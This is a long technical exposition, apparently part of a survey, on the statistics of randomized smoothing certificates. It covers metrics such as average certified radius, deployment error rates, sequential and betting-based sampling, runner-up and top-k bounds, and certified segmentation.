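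Comparing two classifiers on the same images reduces the error because images that are easy or hard for both cancel out. Small differences still mean little, since a lead of 0.6 percentage points in a sample of 500 is a difference of three images.

### How papers report certified accuracy

Many papers shorten "approximate certified accuracy" to "certified accuracy". *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for a recent type of neural network, computes certified accuracy from the predicted label and certified radius of each test sample. The result is approximate certified accuracy when the radii come from noisy copies of the test samples. The shorter name does little harm if the paper also gives α, the number of noisy copies and the number of test images, because readers can then compute the correction.

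Papers should also count abstentions as failures. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to protect personal data, reports abstentions when it measures certified radii and warns that leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. If CERTIFY certifies 245 of 500 images with the correct label and abstains on 100, excluding the abstentions would raise the share from 49% to 61%. For its experiments with actual attacks, *Robust Privacy* makes the classifier always return a label, because otherwise an attack might fail only because the classifier abstained.

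Comparing rates with different denominators can make a certificate look more conservative than it is. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy, which is measured over all inputs, with the survival rate under an actual attack, which is measured only over inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. A model that is correct on 80% of inputs and keeps 90% of those correct under attack has a survival rate of 90% but is correct on only 72% of all inputs after the attack.

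The paper points out this difference but still attributes a gap of up to 30 points to the Clopper-Pearson bound with 200 samples. The denominators probably explain part of that gap. In addition, the attack limits the change to each coordinate, whereas the certificate limits the change's overall length, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the bound.

### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise the certified-accuracy curve by the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over all test images, with misclassified images and abstentions counted as zero. The ACR equals the area under the curve.

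Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that researchers should stop using average certified radius (ACR). They prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR if the sample size n is large enough. Every vote is unanimous, so the radius for each correctly labelled image equals the ceiling from the previous section, which grows without limit as n increases.

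In one example, two classes are equally common, σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One classifier always returns the same class, so it is right on half the images. The other has p_A = 0.9 for the correct class on every image. Which classifier has the higher average certified radius (ACR) depends on the number of samples.

| Samples n | ACR, always the same class | ACR, p_A = 0.9 on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
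| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

With more than 200 samples, the constant classifier has the larger ACR. Certified accuracy gives a clearer comparison. With 100,000 samples, the classifier with p_A = 0.9 has a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 1.0, and the constant classifier has 50%. At radius 1.5, the classifier with p_A = 0.9 falls to 0%, while the constant classifier stays at 50%.

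Improvements on easy images also raise ACR much more than improvements on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, which adds as much to the average as raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 on another image.

To test whether this affects published methods, Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that concentrates on easy images. They discarded hard training images, sampled the easy ones more often, and searched for noise that would still fool the classifier on them. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its average certified radius (ACR) was 0.760, the highest of the methods compared. Ordinary training on noisy images gave 0.562. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 29.0%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary training, but at radius 0 its accuracy was lower, at 59.3% compared with 68.7%.

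Whether this is an improvement depends on the radius that the application needs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that newer training methods have made real progress at large radii, but they object that a single average hides the loss at small radii. Among 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024, they found 10 that adapted the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of these based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

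One recommendation, for a fixed α and n, is to report the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius, as Cohen and colleagues do in their summary table. The resulting curve shows what a training method can achieve when the user knows the required radius in advance, but its points come from different classifiers. The ImageNet classifier with 49% at radius 0.5 uses σ = 0.25, while the one with 12% at radius 3.0 uses σ = 1.00 and is correct on only 44% of unaltered images. Picking the best of several noisy results on the same 500 images also makes the reported value slightly too high on average.

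When α or n may vary, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with a large n such as 100,000. If one classifier has a larger share of images above every value of p_A from 0.5 to 1, it is better at every radius and for every sample size. Readers can also use this distribution to compute certified accuracy for their own α and n, which they cannot do from ACR or a single curve.

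### Certificates in a deployed system

Suppose a company runs CERTIFY on a photograph x and obtains the label "fox" with radius R. It later receives an altered copy x′ within this radius and runs PREDICT on it. It expects PREDICT to return "fox" or abstain. This can fail only if CERTIFY issued a false certificate for x or PREDICT returns a class other than g(x′). Each error has probability at most α, so the probability of failure is at most 2α. At the usual α = 0.001, this bound is 0.2%, and running both procedures at α/2 lowers it to 0.1%.

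The limit of 2α holds even if the attacker sees the certificate before choosing x′. PREDICT draws fresh noise afterwards, so its error rate at x′ is still at most α.

Certified accuracy describes the smoothed classifier g. PREDICT's accuracy under attack can be lower than certified accuracy because an attacker can force it to abstain. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) found that PREDICT's accuracy on attacked images increased with the number of noisy copies because it abstained less often.

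In many applications, the system receives only x′, not the original image. It can then run CERTIFY on x′. As Zargarbashi and colleagues explain, a certificate around x′ also covers the original if the original lies within the certified radius. In that case, the answer matches g's answer on the original. The error rate is α rather than 2α because the system runs only one procedure.

This approach requires a larger margin. Moving an image by r can reduce its certified radius by as much as r, so the original image needs a radius of 2r to guarantee that g still has a radius of r after the attack. With σ = 0.50, Cohen and colleagues certify 46% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 but only 37% at radius 1.0. If attackers can change an image by up to 0.5 and the system requires a certificate of radius 0.5 for every image it receives, the 37% figure applies. Even for these images, CERTIFY may abstain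 or return a slightly smaller radius because of sampling error.

Each additional query is another chance of error. Suppose an attacker finds an image on which two classes are almost tied, and PREDICT uses 100 noisy copies at α = 0.001. Each run has a probability of about 0.0004 of returning the less likely class. If the attacker submits the image 1,000 times and the system draws new noise each time, the probability of at least one wrong answer is about 35%.

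Storing the first answer for each image stops an attacker from resubmitting the same image to get a new answer, but the attacker can change one pixel slightly and try again. A system that expects at most T queries can keep its total error rate at or below α by running each query with an error rate of α/T. For a million queries and a total error rate of 0.001, the rate per query is one in a billion. If 100 votes are split between two classes, the leading class then needs 81 votes for PREDICT to return it, compared with 67 at a per-query rate of 0.001. A unanimous vote needs 31 samples instead of 11. The system will abstain more often on close votes, which also makes it easier for an attacker to force abstentions.

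Researchers who try to disprove a certificate face the same problem. Suppose g still returns "fox" at x′, but each noisy copy of x′ is classified as "fox" with a probability of only 0.53 and as one rival class otherwise. A majority vote over 100 noisy copies then returns the rival about 24% of the time, even though the certificate is valid. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) raises this objection to a paper that reported successful attacks on certified images, and also reports a failed attempt to reproduce them. Showing that a certificate is false also requires a confidence bound on the class probabilities at x′, and anyone who tests many candidates for x′ must divide the error rate among them.

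## Deciding during sampling when to stop

CERTIFY's guarantee holds only if the user fixes the number of noisy copies, n, before sampling begins. Stopping as soon as the bound is high enough, or running CERTIFY again after an abstention, can push the chance of a false certificate above α. A fixed n also wastes samples, because most images need far fewer than the usual 100,000. Sequential methods let the votes determine when sampling ends while keeping the error rate at α.

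### Reruns and repeated looks

In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5, a target radius of 0.5 and an image whose p_A is just below the threshold of 0.8413, CERTIFY issues a false certificate in about one run in a thousand. A user who makes up to ten runs with fresh noise and reports the first success issues a false certificate with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. With up to 693 runs, the probability reaches one half. Each run is valid on its own, but the user chooses which one to report based on its result. A user who wants ten attempts can fix that number beforehand and run each at α/10.

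Repeatedly checking a single growing sample has a similar effect. Suppose the candidate's probability is just below one half, and the user computes the Clopper-Pearson bound at α = 0.001 after every vote. The bound exceeds one half if the candidate has 10 votes out of 10, 13 out of 14 or 16 out of 18. The probability of a false certificate is 0.10% by the 10th vote, 0.16% by the 14th and 0.19% by the 18th, and it keeps growing, although each check alone errs at most 0.1% of the time. The law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far random averages stray from their mean, implies that if the probability is exactly one half, someone who checks forever will eventually get a false certificate. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), a paper on testing robots, likewise warns that extra looks or a stopping rule that depends on the data invalidate the guarantee of classical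 tests.

Stopping early cannot cause a false certificate if CERTIFY abstains or if the remaining votes cannot change the result. With n = 100, CERTIFY needs 66 votes to return a class, so it can stop at the 66th vote for the candidate or the 35th against it. This saves little for images where nearly all votes agree. With n = 100,000, CERTIFY needs about 50,490 votes, so it must run the classifier that many times even if every vote is for the candidate.

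*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) extends this idea to any test with a fixed sample size N. After each observation, the user computes the probability, under the null hypothesis, that the final test will reject. The user may stop at any point and reject at random with that probability. A user who continues to N gets the original test. Rejection can still take many observations. For a test of p = 1/2 with N = 100,000, the rejection probability after 1,000 unanimous votes is only about 53%.

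### Why a fixed n wastes samples

In the example with σ = 0.5 and a target radius of 0.5, a fixed sample of 40 is enough if all the votes agree. CERTIFY draws 100,000 samples, 2,500 times as many, even for images that it could never certify at that radius.

Voráček attributes the waste to users fixing α and n, which determines β, the probability of failing to certify an image that is robust at the target radius. Far from the threshold, β is needlessly small. If the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, a test with 1,000 samples errs only about twice in a billion tries. Near the threshold, even 100,000 samples may not be enough. An image with p_A = 0.8423, just 0.001 above the threshold for radius 0.5, needs about 1.3 million samples for an even chance of certification. Voráček therefore proposes fixing α and β and letting n vary from image to image. Lowering n for all images,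 as Seferis and colleagues did, saves time but also takes samples away from the images that need them.

### A few preset sample sizes

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, test at a few sample sizes that they fix in advance. The user also chooses the target radius r beforehand. With s stages, the procedure works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate class from a small first batch, as CERTIFY does.
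2. Draw n₁ fresh samples and compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability at error rate α/s. If it gives a radius of at least r, certify r and stop.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper bound at error rate β/(s − 1). If even this bound gives a radius below r, abstain and stop.
4. Otherwise, repeat with a larger fresh sample. Abstain if the last stage settles nothing.

A false certificate requires a lower bound that is too high in at least one stage. Each stage has probability at most α/s of this, so by a union bound the probability of a false certificate is at most α. Voráček calls the method "only a heuristics", but the only heuristic part is the choice of stage sizes, which affects only the number of samples.

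Horváth and colleagues recommend stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples. At α = 0.001, each of the four lower bounds then has an error rate of 0.00025. The last stage is larger than CERTIFY's 100,000 samples to make up for this stricter rate. By their formula, matching CERTIFY's largest certifiable radius takes 120,069 samples, so 120,000 is negligibly short. The formula only covers unanimous votes. For mixed votes, the gap between the observed share and the last stage's bound is about 3% larger than with CERTIFY, so the method can fail to certify a few borderline images.

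The table shows where the procedure stopped on CIFAR-10 for a classifier trained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped after 100 samples | 75.4% | 48.8% |
| Stopped at the 1,000-sample stage | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| Stopped at the 10,000-sample stage | 5.6% | 29.4% |
| Reached the 120,000-sample stage | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Reduction in samples | 20.4 times | 5.9 times |

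The savings are smaller at r = 0.75, which is 3σ, because even a unanimous vote certifies at most 1.41σ in the first stage and 2.40σ in the second. Sampling can therefore stop in these stages only with an abstention. At r = 0.25, the average image uses about 4,900 samples, and about 80% of all samples go to the 3% of images that reach the last stage.

The reduction of up to 55 times reported in the paper's abstract comes from an ensemble of ten networks at r = 0.25. An ensemble averages the scores of several networks before choosing a class. This makes its votes more consistent, so sampling stops early for more images. For a single network, the largest reduction in a comparison of stage sizes was 34 times.

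Each stage ignores the votes from earlier stages, but the union bound also allows pooling them. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which checks whether a compiler preserves a neural network's behaviour, computes Clopper-Pearson bounds from the pooled count after every batch and divides the error rate equally among the planned checks. For Horváth and colleagues' stages, pooling would save at most 11,100 of the 131,100 samples.

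Staging would also work for PREDICT. On ImageNet, PREDICT abstains on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 4% with 1,000. A user could run it with 100 samples at α/2 and, only if it abstains, run it again with 1,000 fresh samples at α/2. This would take a little over 220 samples per image on average, and the abstention rate would be close to that of a single run with 1,000 samples.

### Choosing n from a first estimate

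Horváth and colleagues decide only whether an image is robust at one radius. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, keep the variable radius of CERTIFY but choose the sample size n separately for each image. The user sets a desired sample size, such as 100,000, and the largest acceptable loss of radius compared with using that many samples, such as 0.05.

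A program first tabulates, for each possible p_A, the smallest n that keeps the loss within this limit. With σ = 1 and α = 0.001, n is about 4,800 for p_A = 0.8, 17,000 for p_A = 0.99 and 82,000 for p_A = 1. The radius is most sensitive to the bound when p_A is close to 1, so these images get the most samples. For each image, the program then draws 1,000 noisy copies, computes a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for p_A, and looks up n at both ends of the interval. It takes the larger n, draws the remaining samples and computes the usual lower bound from all the votes.

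Chen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the chosen n meets the limit on the loss, and that no smaller n would do so for every p_A in the interval. But they define the loss by assuming that the observed vote share equals p_A at both sample sizes. The real vote share varies, so the loss on a particular image can exceed the limit.

These results do not cover false certificates. The first 1,000 votes are used to choose both the class and n, then counted again in the final bound, which is computed at the full α as if n had been fixed in advance. The coverage proof for Clopper-Pearson therefore does not apply. The practical effect is probably small, because the first 1,000 votes are only about 4% of the average total in the main ImageNet experiment. A simple repair is to choose the class and n from the first 1,000 votes and compute the bound only from fresh ones. Given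 any outcome of the first batch, n is then fixed before the second is drawn, so the proof of Proposition 2 applies unchanged.

On ImageNet with σ = 1, the method used an average of 25,987 samples per image and took 250 minutes for 500 images, against 962 minutes with 100,000 samples per image. Its average certified radius was 0.958, against 0.917 for a fixed n of 26,000, which took the same time. At radius 3.5, certified accuracy was 13.4% with the adaptive sizes and zero with the fixed size, which cannot certify a radius above 3.46. At radius 1.0, the adaptive sizes did slightly worse, with 31.8% against 32.6%. The method shifts samples from less confident images to more confident ones, which favours the average certified radius for the reason Sun and colleagues criticise.

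### Intervals that are all correct together

The methods so far let the user decide whether to stop at only a few points. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α, all the intervals contain the true probability. The user can therefore stop as soon as an interval lies entirely above or below the threshold being tested, or continue past 100,000 samples if none does.

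The simplest way to construct confidence intervals that remain valid whenever sampling stops is a union bound over all sample sizes. The interval after t samples gets an error rate α_t, and these rates must add up to the overall error rate α. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests explanations of how neural networks work internally, sets α_t = 6α/(π²t²) and uses Hoeffding's inequality. At t = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the interval extends 0.105 on either side of the observed share, compared with 0.062 for an interval computed only once.

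Voráček reduces this cost by computing a new interval only when the sample size has doubled. The interval at t = 2ᵏ uses Clopper-Pearson bounds with error rate

α_k = α/(k(k + 1)),

which is α/2 at 2 samples, α/6 at 4 and α/12 at 8. Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the rates add up to exactly α. Between doublings, the last interval stays in force. After 65,536 samples, k is only 16 and the error rate is α/272. With α = 0.001, the bound then lies 4.48 standard errors from the observed share, instead of 3.09 for a single look.

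Each end of the interval has its own error rate of α_k. A lower limit above p can produce a false certificate, while an upper limit below p can only cause an unnecessary abstention. Only one of these mistakes is possible for a given image and radius, because the image is either robust enough at that radius or not.

The error rates must fall fast enough for their sum to be finite. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an interval equivalent to an error rate of α/(k + 1) at 2ᵏ samples. The sum of these rates grows without limit, and the first 18, up to 131,072 samples, already total about 3.5α. A union bound therefore does not prove the coverage the paper claims for this interval.

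In his experiments, Voráček increases the sample size by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2 between intervals, with error rates of 5α/((k + 4)(k + 5)), which also add up to α. With more frequent checks, sampling stops sooner after the evidence becomes sufficient, but each check has a smaller error rate.

### Betting against a probability

Voráček's other confidence sequence comes from an imaginary betting game. To test whether the true probability of "fox" is p, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each vote before seeing it. A bet on "fox" pays 1/p times the stake if the vote is "fox", and a bet on "not fox" pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake if it is not. If the true probability is p, these odds are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1 under any strategy. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the true probability is not p.

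The gambler puts a share q̂ of the current wealth on "fox" and the rest on "not fox". If x_i is 1 when vote i is "fox" and 0 otherwise, the wealth after t votes is

W_t(p) = ∏ (q̂_i/p)^(x_i) · ((1 − q̂_i)/(1 − p))^(1 − x_i),

where the product runs over i = 1 to t. If the gambler knew the true probability, betting exactly that share on "fox" would make wealth grow fastest in the long run. This rule is the Kelly criterion. The true probability is unknown, so Voráček uses q̂ = (H + ½)/(m + 1) after H "fox" votes out of m. Without the added ½, the gambler would stake everything on "fox" after one "fox" vote and lose it all at the first dissenting vote.

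By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with wealth 1, and whose wealth never becomes negative, has probability at most 1/a of ever reaching wealth a. If the gambler stops on reaching a, the expected wealth is still at most 1. It is also at least a times the probability of reaching a, so that probability is at most 1/a. The confidence sequence drops a value of p once the wealth in the game for that value reaches 1/α. Applying the inequality with a = 1/α shows that the sequence ever drops the true p with probability at most α.

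For example, if p = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the wealth must reach 1,000. If every vote is "fox", q̂ starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.75, 0.83, 0.875 and 0.9. Each win multiplies the wealth by 2q̂.

| "Fox" votes, all unanimous | Wealth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 180 |
| 12 | 660 |
| 13 | 1,270 |

The gambler rejects p = 0.5 after 13 votes. If the fifth vote had been "dog", the gambler would have got back only double the tenth of the wealth staked on "dog", and the wealth would have dropped from 4.4 to 0.9. With one dissenting vote, rejection takes 19 votes in total. The final wealth depends only on the vote counts, so it is the same wherever the dissenting vote falls among the 19.

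The gambler's stakes do not depend on p, so one sequence of bets can test every p between 0 and 1, without a separate game for each. The logarithm of the wealth is a convex function of p, so the values of p not yet rejected form an interval, and a program can find its two ends by bisection. If the radius is fixed in advance, the program can tabulate the number of votes needed at each t before sampling starts, and checking a new vote then takes only a table lookup.

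If the vote is unanimous, certifying radius 0.5 at σ = 0.5 takes 55 samples with betting and 64 with the doubling schedule. Horváth and colleagues' method would stop at 100, the end of its first stage. The minimum for a fixed sample is 40, but only a user who knew in advance that the vote would be unanimous could choose that size.

### How fast the intervals shrink

The width of a single fixed-n interval shrinks roughly as √(log(1/α)/n). Apart from constant factors, Voráček proves that the widths of the two confidence sequences after t samples are at most

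- √((log(1/α) + log log t)/t) for the union bound, and
- √((log(1/α) + log t)/t) for betting.

The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no confidence sequence can shrink faster than the union-bound rate for large t. Voráček also cites a finite-sample result and concludes that his union-bound method is optimal. The method is optimal only up to constant factors, so another valid method could need, say, half as many samples.

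The union bound's faster rate also gives it no advantage at practical sample sizes. At t = 65,536, the doubling schedule effectively adds ln 272, or 5.6, to log(1/α), while betting adds about 5.8 when the votes are mixed. The union-bound interval is also updated only at each doubling, whereas the betting interval uses every vote.

The extra log t comes from not knowing p_A in advance, not from being allowed to stop at any time. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), which certifies that a software update changes a model's behaviour only where intended, attributes the logarithmic term in a similar bound to the unknown true rate. A gambler who knew the true probability could use it as the stake from the start. If the threshold is 0.8413 and p_A is 0.95, that gambler would need roughly 120 samples on average to show that p_A is above the threshold, while one who has to learn p_A from the votes would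 need roughly 160.

The same paper distinguishes between testing one threshold and using a confidence sequence, which covers all thresholds at once. After stopping, a user of a confidence sequence can report any radius the current interval supports, even one larger than the original target.

### Samples needed on CIFAR-10

Voráček compared his methods with Horváth and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1. The task was to decide whether each image was certifiably robust at a given radius. He then repeated the experiment with a retrained model. The table gives the average number of samples per image and the reported spread.

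| Model and radius | Horváth and colleagues | Union bound | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, r = 0.5 | 1,976 ± 41 | 635 ± 157 | 531 ± 157 |
| Original, r = 1.25 | 3,593 ± 574 | 2,557 ± 234 | 2,169 ± 257 |
| Original, r = 2 | 4,623 ± 47 | 2,670 ± 271 | 2,130 ± 339 |
| Retrained, r = 0.5 | 4,150 ± 523 | 2,665 ± 78 | 2,206 ± 150 |
| Retrained, r = 1.25 | 2,266 ± 640 | 1,674 ± 37 | 1,665 ± 84 |
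| Retrained, r = 2 | 4,760 ± 131 | 3,717 ± 361 | 3,932 ± 199 |

Both confidence sequences needed fewer samples than the staged method in every row. The staged method used 3.7 times as many samples as betting at radius 0.5 with the original model, but only 1.2 times as many at radius 2 with the retrained one. The difference between betting and the union bound was often within the spread, and the union bound needed slightly fewer samples in the last row.

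Retraining the model changed some average sample counts more than switching methods did. At radius 0.5, betting needed four times as many samples with the retrained model as with the original. A few images close to the threshold can dominate the average. An image that goes through all four stages of Horváth and colleagues' method uses 131,100 samples, which adds 262 to the average over 500 images.

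Betting reduced the running time by a smaller factor than it reduced the number of samples. At radius 0.5 with the original model, betting took 0.05 seconds per image and the staged method took 0.13 seconds, a factor of 2.6. Graphics processors run most efficiently on large batches, so Voráček filled each batch of 100 with noisy copies of several undecided images.

He also tested the task that Chen and colleagues address, finding a sufficiently precise radius. With a confidence sequence, sampling can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, and the guarantee still holds. To reach a width of 0.02 at 99.9% confidence, betting needed 47,215 samples on average, the union bound 49,198 and the staged method 94,900. He did not include Chen and colleagues' procedure in this comparison.

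Even a few hundred runs per image may be too slow for a system that must answer immediately. *RRISE* (2026) points out that early stopping still requires noisy runs at test time, and instead trains a separate model to estimate the radius.

### When a fixed n is still the better choice

Sequential methods save the most samples when the user needs a yes-or-no answer at one radius. A certified-accuracy curve requires, for each image, the largest radius that the samples can support. If sampling stops once an image passes a target radius of 0.5, the recorded radius may be barely above 0.5, even if 100,000 samples would have certified a radius of 3. For this reason, Voráček does not use such curves to compare sequential methods.

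A user could run a confidence sequence to 100,000 samples for every image and plot the curve from the final intervals. The curve would be valid but slightly worse than with a fixed n, because the error rate also covers every earlier point where the user could have stopped. With betting at α = 0.001, the radius drops from 3.81σ to 3.65σ for a unanimous vote and from 2.29σ to 2.27σ for 99,000 votes out of 100,000.

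Some new work still uses fixed sample sizes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), which certifies whole sequences of a controller's decisions, takes the number of trials as an input and requires the user to fix the sampling schedule beforehand.

Sequential methods also need a limit on the number of samples. If p_A is exactly at the threshold, a valid confidence sequence will, with probability at least 1 − α, never exclude the threshold. The user must then abstain when the limit is reached, which does not affect the error rate.

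## Certificates that need several bounds for one input

CERTIFY bounds one probability per image and assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class. A second bound, on the runner-up's probability p_B, can enlarge the radius and make it possible to certify images on which CERTIFY abstains. Other tasks need many more bounds. A segmentation model, for example, labels every pixel of an image, and each label needs its own bound. Any of these bounds can fail, so they have to share the error rate α.

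### A separate bound on the runner-up

Suppose the first batch of samples made "fox" the candidate. From the second batch we compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound L on the probability of "fox" at error rate λα, and an upper bound U on the runner-up's probability at error rate (1 − λ)α, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. By the union bound, both hold with probability at least 1 − α, even though the two counts depend on each other. If L exceeds U, the radius theorem gives

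R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(L) − Φ⁻¹(U)).

The true runner-up, the rival class B with the highest true probability, is unknown. With 1,000 classes, bounding all 999 rivals would leave each a tiny share of α. Voráček instead computes the upper bound U only for the rival with the most votes. Because B is a fixed class, its vote count is binomial, and an upper bound computed from that count is too low with probability at most (1 − λ)α. The rival with the most votes has at least as many votes as B, and the upper bound rises with the count. U is therefore at least as high as the bound from B's count, so it is valid whenever that bound is.

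When both bounds hold, a wrong candidate still leads only to an abstention. If "fox" is not the most likely class, B is at least as likely as "fox", so L cannot exceed U.

L does not have to exceed one half. The table shows three possible votes among 10,000 noisy copies, with α = 0.001 and λ = ½. The last column treats the vote shares as the exact probabilities.

| Votes for fox, dog, cat | One bound | Two bounds | Exact probabilities |
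|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000, 4,000, 0 | 0.214σ | 0.212σ | 0.253σ |
| 6,000, 2,000, 2,000 | 0.214σ | 0.503σ | 0.547σ |
| 4,500, 3,000, 2,500 | abstains | 0.157σ | 0.199σ |

When all remaining votes go to "dog", the second bound adds no information, and halving the error rate for L reduces the radius by about 1%. When those votes split equally between "dog" and "cat", the radius more than doubles. In the last row, where CERTIFY abstains, two bounds certify a small radius.

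### How much the second bound gains in practice

Cohen and colleagues justify the single bound by observing that, for their classifiers, the votes the top class does not get typically go to one runner-up rather than spreading evenly over all the other classes. If this always happened, every image would resemble the first row of the table.

Voráček compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The average certified radius was 0.50 with one bound and 0.61 with two, an increase of 22%. The choice of λ made no significant difference, as expected, since α affects the radius only weakly.

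The two findings are compatible, because even a modest spread of votes among the other classes can noticeably increase the radius. If p_A is 0.7 and three quarters of the remaining probability belongs to one class, p_B is 0.225. The radius is then 0.64σ, 22% more than the 0.52σ given by p_B = 0.3. Cohen and colleagues don't report how concentrated the remaining probability was, and Voráček tested only one noise level. Heavy noise lowers p_A, and the second bound helps most when p_A is low, so the gain is probably smaller at lower noise levels such as σ = 0.25.

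The second bound needs no extra runs of the classifier, since the votes for all classes are already available. It also works with sequential sampling, for which Voráček suggests running one confidence sequence for the top class and another for the rival with the most votes so far.

### Keeping a label among the top k

Some applications only need the right label to be among the k most likely classes. Let p_l be the probability of label l, and let q be the k-th largest probability among the other classes. A change of length ‖δ‖ can lower Φ⁻¹(p_l) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the corresponding value for any other class by at most the same amount. The label therefore stays in the top k within a radius of

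(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

because at most k − 1 classes can be ahead of it there. For k = 1 this is the usual formula.

*Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) improves on this rule by also using the combined probability of several rival labels, since k of them must overtake the label at the same time. The resulting condition has no closed-form solution, so a program finds the radius by binary search.

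The null hypothesis is that some change shorter than r moves the label out of the top k. Rejecting it requires a lower bound for the label and upper bounds for the other labels that all hold at once with probability at least 1 − α. According to the paper, Sison and Glaz's established method for simultaneous bounds reaches this level only approximately. Clopper-Pearson bounds with a Bonferroni correction guarantee it. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each corrected bound has an error rate of one in a million and lies about 4.75 standard errors from the observed share.

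For the simple formula, k + 1 bounds are enough, so each can use the error rate α/(k + 1). The k rivals with the highest true probabilities each have a probability of at least q. If the upper bounds for all k of them hold, each of those bounds is also at least q. The rival with the k-th most votes has at least as many votes as one of these k rivals, so its upper bound is at least q too.

Suppose 10,000 copies give 4,000 votes for "fox", 3,000 for "dog", 2,000 for "cat" and 1,000 for "wolf". At an error rate of α = 0.001, "dog" is certified to stay in the top two within 0.11σ, although it does not lead. This α covers all the bounds behind that statement. A second statement, that "fox" also stays in the top two, would need its own share of α.

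### Two million pixels at once

Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, such as "road" or "pedestrian". *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) explains why CERTIFY does not extend to it directly. If we treat the whole labelled image as one class, a single pixel whose label changes from run to run changes the class each time, and no class gets a majority. If we certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius, one unstable pixel forces an abstention for the entire image.

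The SegCertify method lets the smoothed model abstain on individual pixels. The user chooses a threshold τ of at least one half, and the model labels a pixel only if the pixel's top class has probability above τ. All labelled pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ). With σ = 0.25, this radius is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.41 for τ = 0.95.

The procedure has three steps:

1. As in CERTIFY, choose a candidate class for each pixel from a small first batch, then count its votes in n fresh runs.
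2. For each pixel, compute the one-sided binomial p-value for the null hypothesis that the candidate's probability is at most τ.
3. Apply a correction for multiple tests, and abstain on every pixel whose null hypothesis survives.

Each run labels all the pixels, so certifying a whole image takes no more runs than certifying one pixel.

A photograph in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has N = 1,024 × 2,048 = 2,097,152 pixels. Testing each pixel at α = 0.001 without a correction would allow an average of up to 2,097 falsely certified pixels per image. The Bonferroni correction, described earlier for test sets, lowers the allowed error rate for each pixel to α/N, and Holm's method raises that rate as more pixels pass their tests. Both methods keep the probability of falsely certifying any pixel at or below α, even though all pixels share the same noise draws.

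The table shows how many of 100 votes a pixel needs at τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001.

| Correction | What α limits | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | An error at one given pixel | 89 |
| Bonferroni | Any error in the image | 98 |
| Holm | Any error in the image | 98, or 97 if at least 78% of pixels have 98 or more |
| Bonferroni with tolerance | 2,097 or more errors in the image | 94 |

Holm's method lowers the number of votes required by at most one or two here. The last row uses a weaker guarantee, which Fischer and colleagues also discuss, that allows a limited number of false pixels. If each test uses kα/N, the expected number of errors is at most kα, so the probability of k or more errors is at most α.

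Fischer and colleagues prefer p-values to Clopper-Pearson bounds because a pixel far above the threshold gets a very small p-value, which can offset larger ones. This advantage exists only with Holm's method. With Bonferroni, the two tools accept the same pixels, because the Clopper-Pearson bound inverts the same test.

The correction also limits how high τ can be. A unanimous vote has a p-value of τⁿ, which must be at most α/N. For n = 300, τ can be at most about 0.931. Fischer and colleagues found that certified accuracy on Cityscapes declined gradually up to τ = 0.92 and then collapsed, as expected from this limit.

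On 100 Cityscapes images, with τ = 0.75, σ = 0.25 and n = 100, SegCertify labelled 88% of pixels correctly with a certificate and abstained on 6%. The same network without smoothing was 89% accurate, and an ordinarily trained network was 96% accurate. Certification took about 76 seconds per image, of which the p-values took roughly 30 seconds and Holm's method 0.1 seconds. On Pascal Context, a harder dataset with 59 classes, the best certified accuracy was 55%, with SegCertify abstaining on 22% of pixels.

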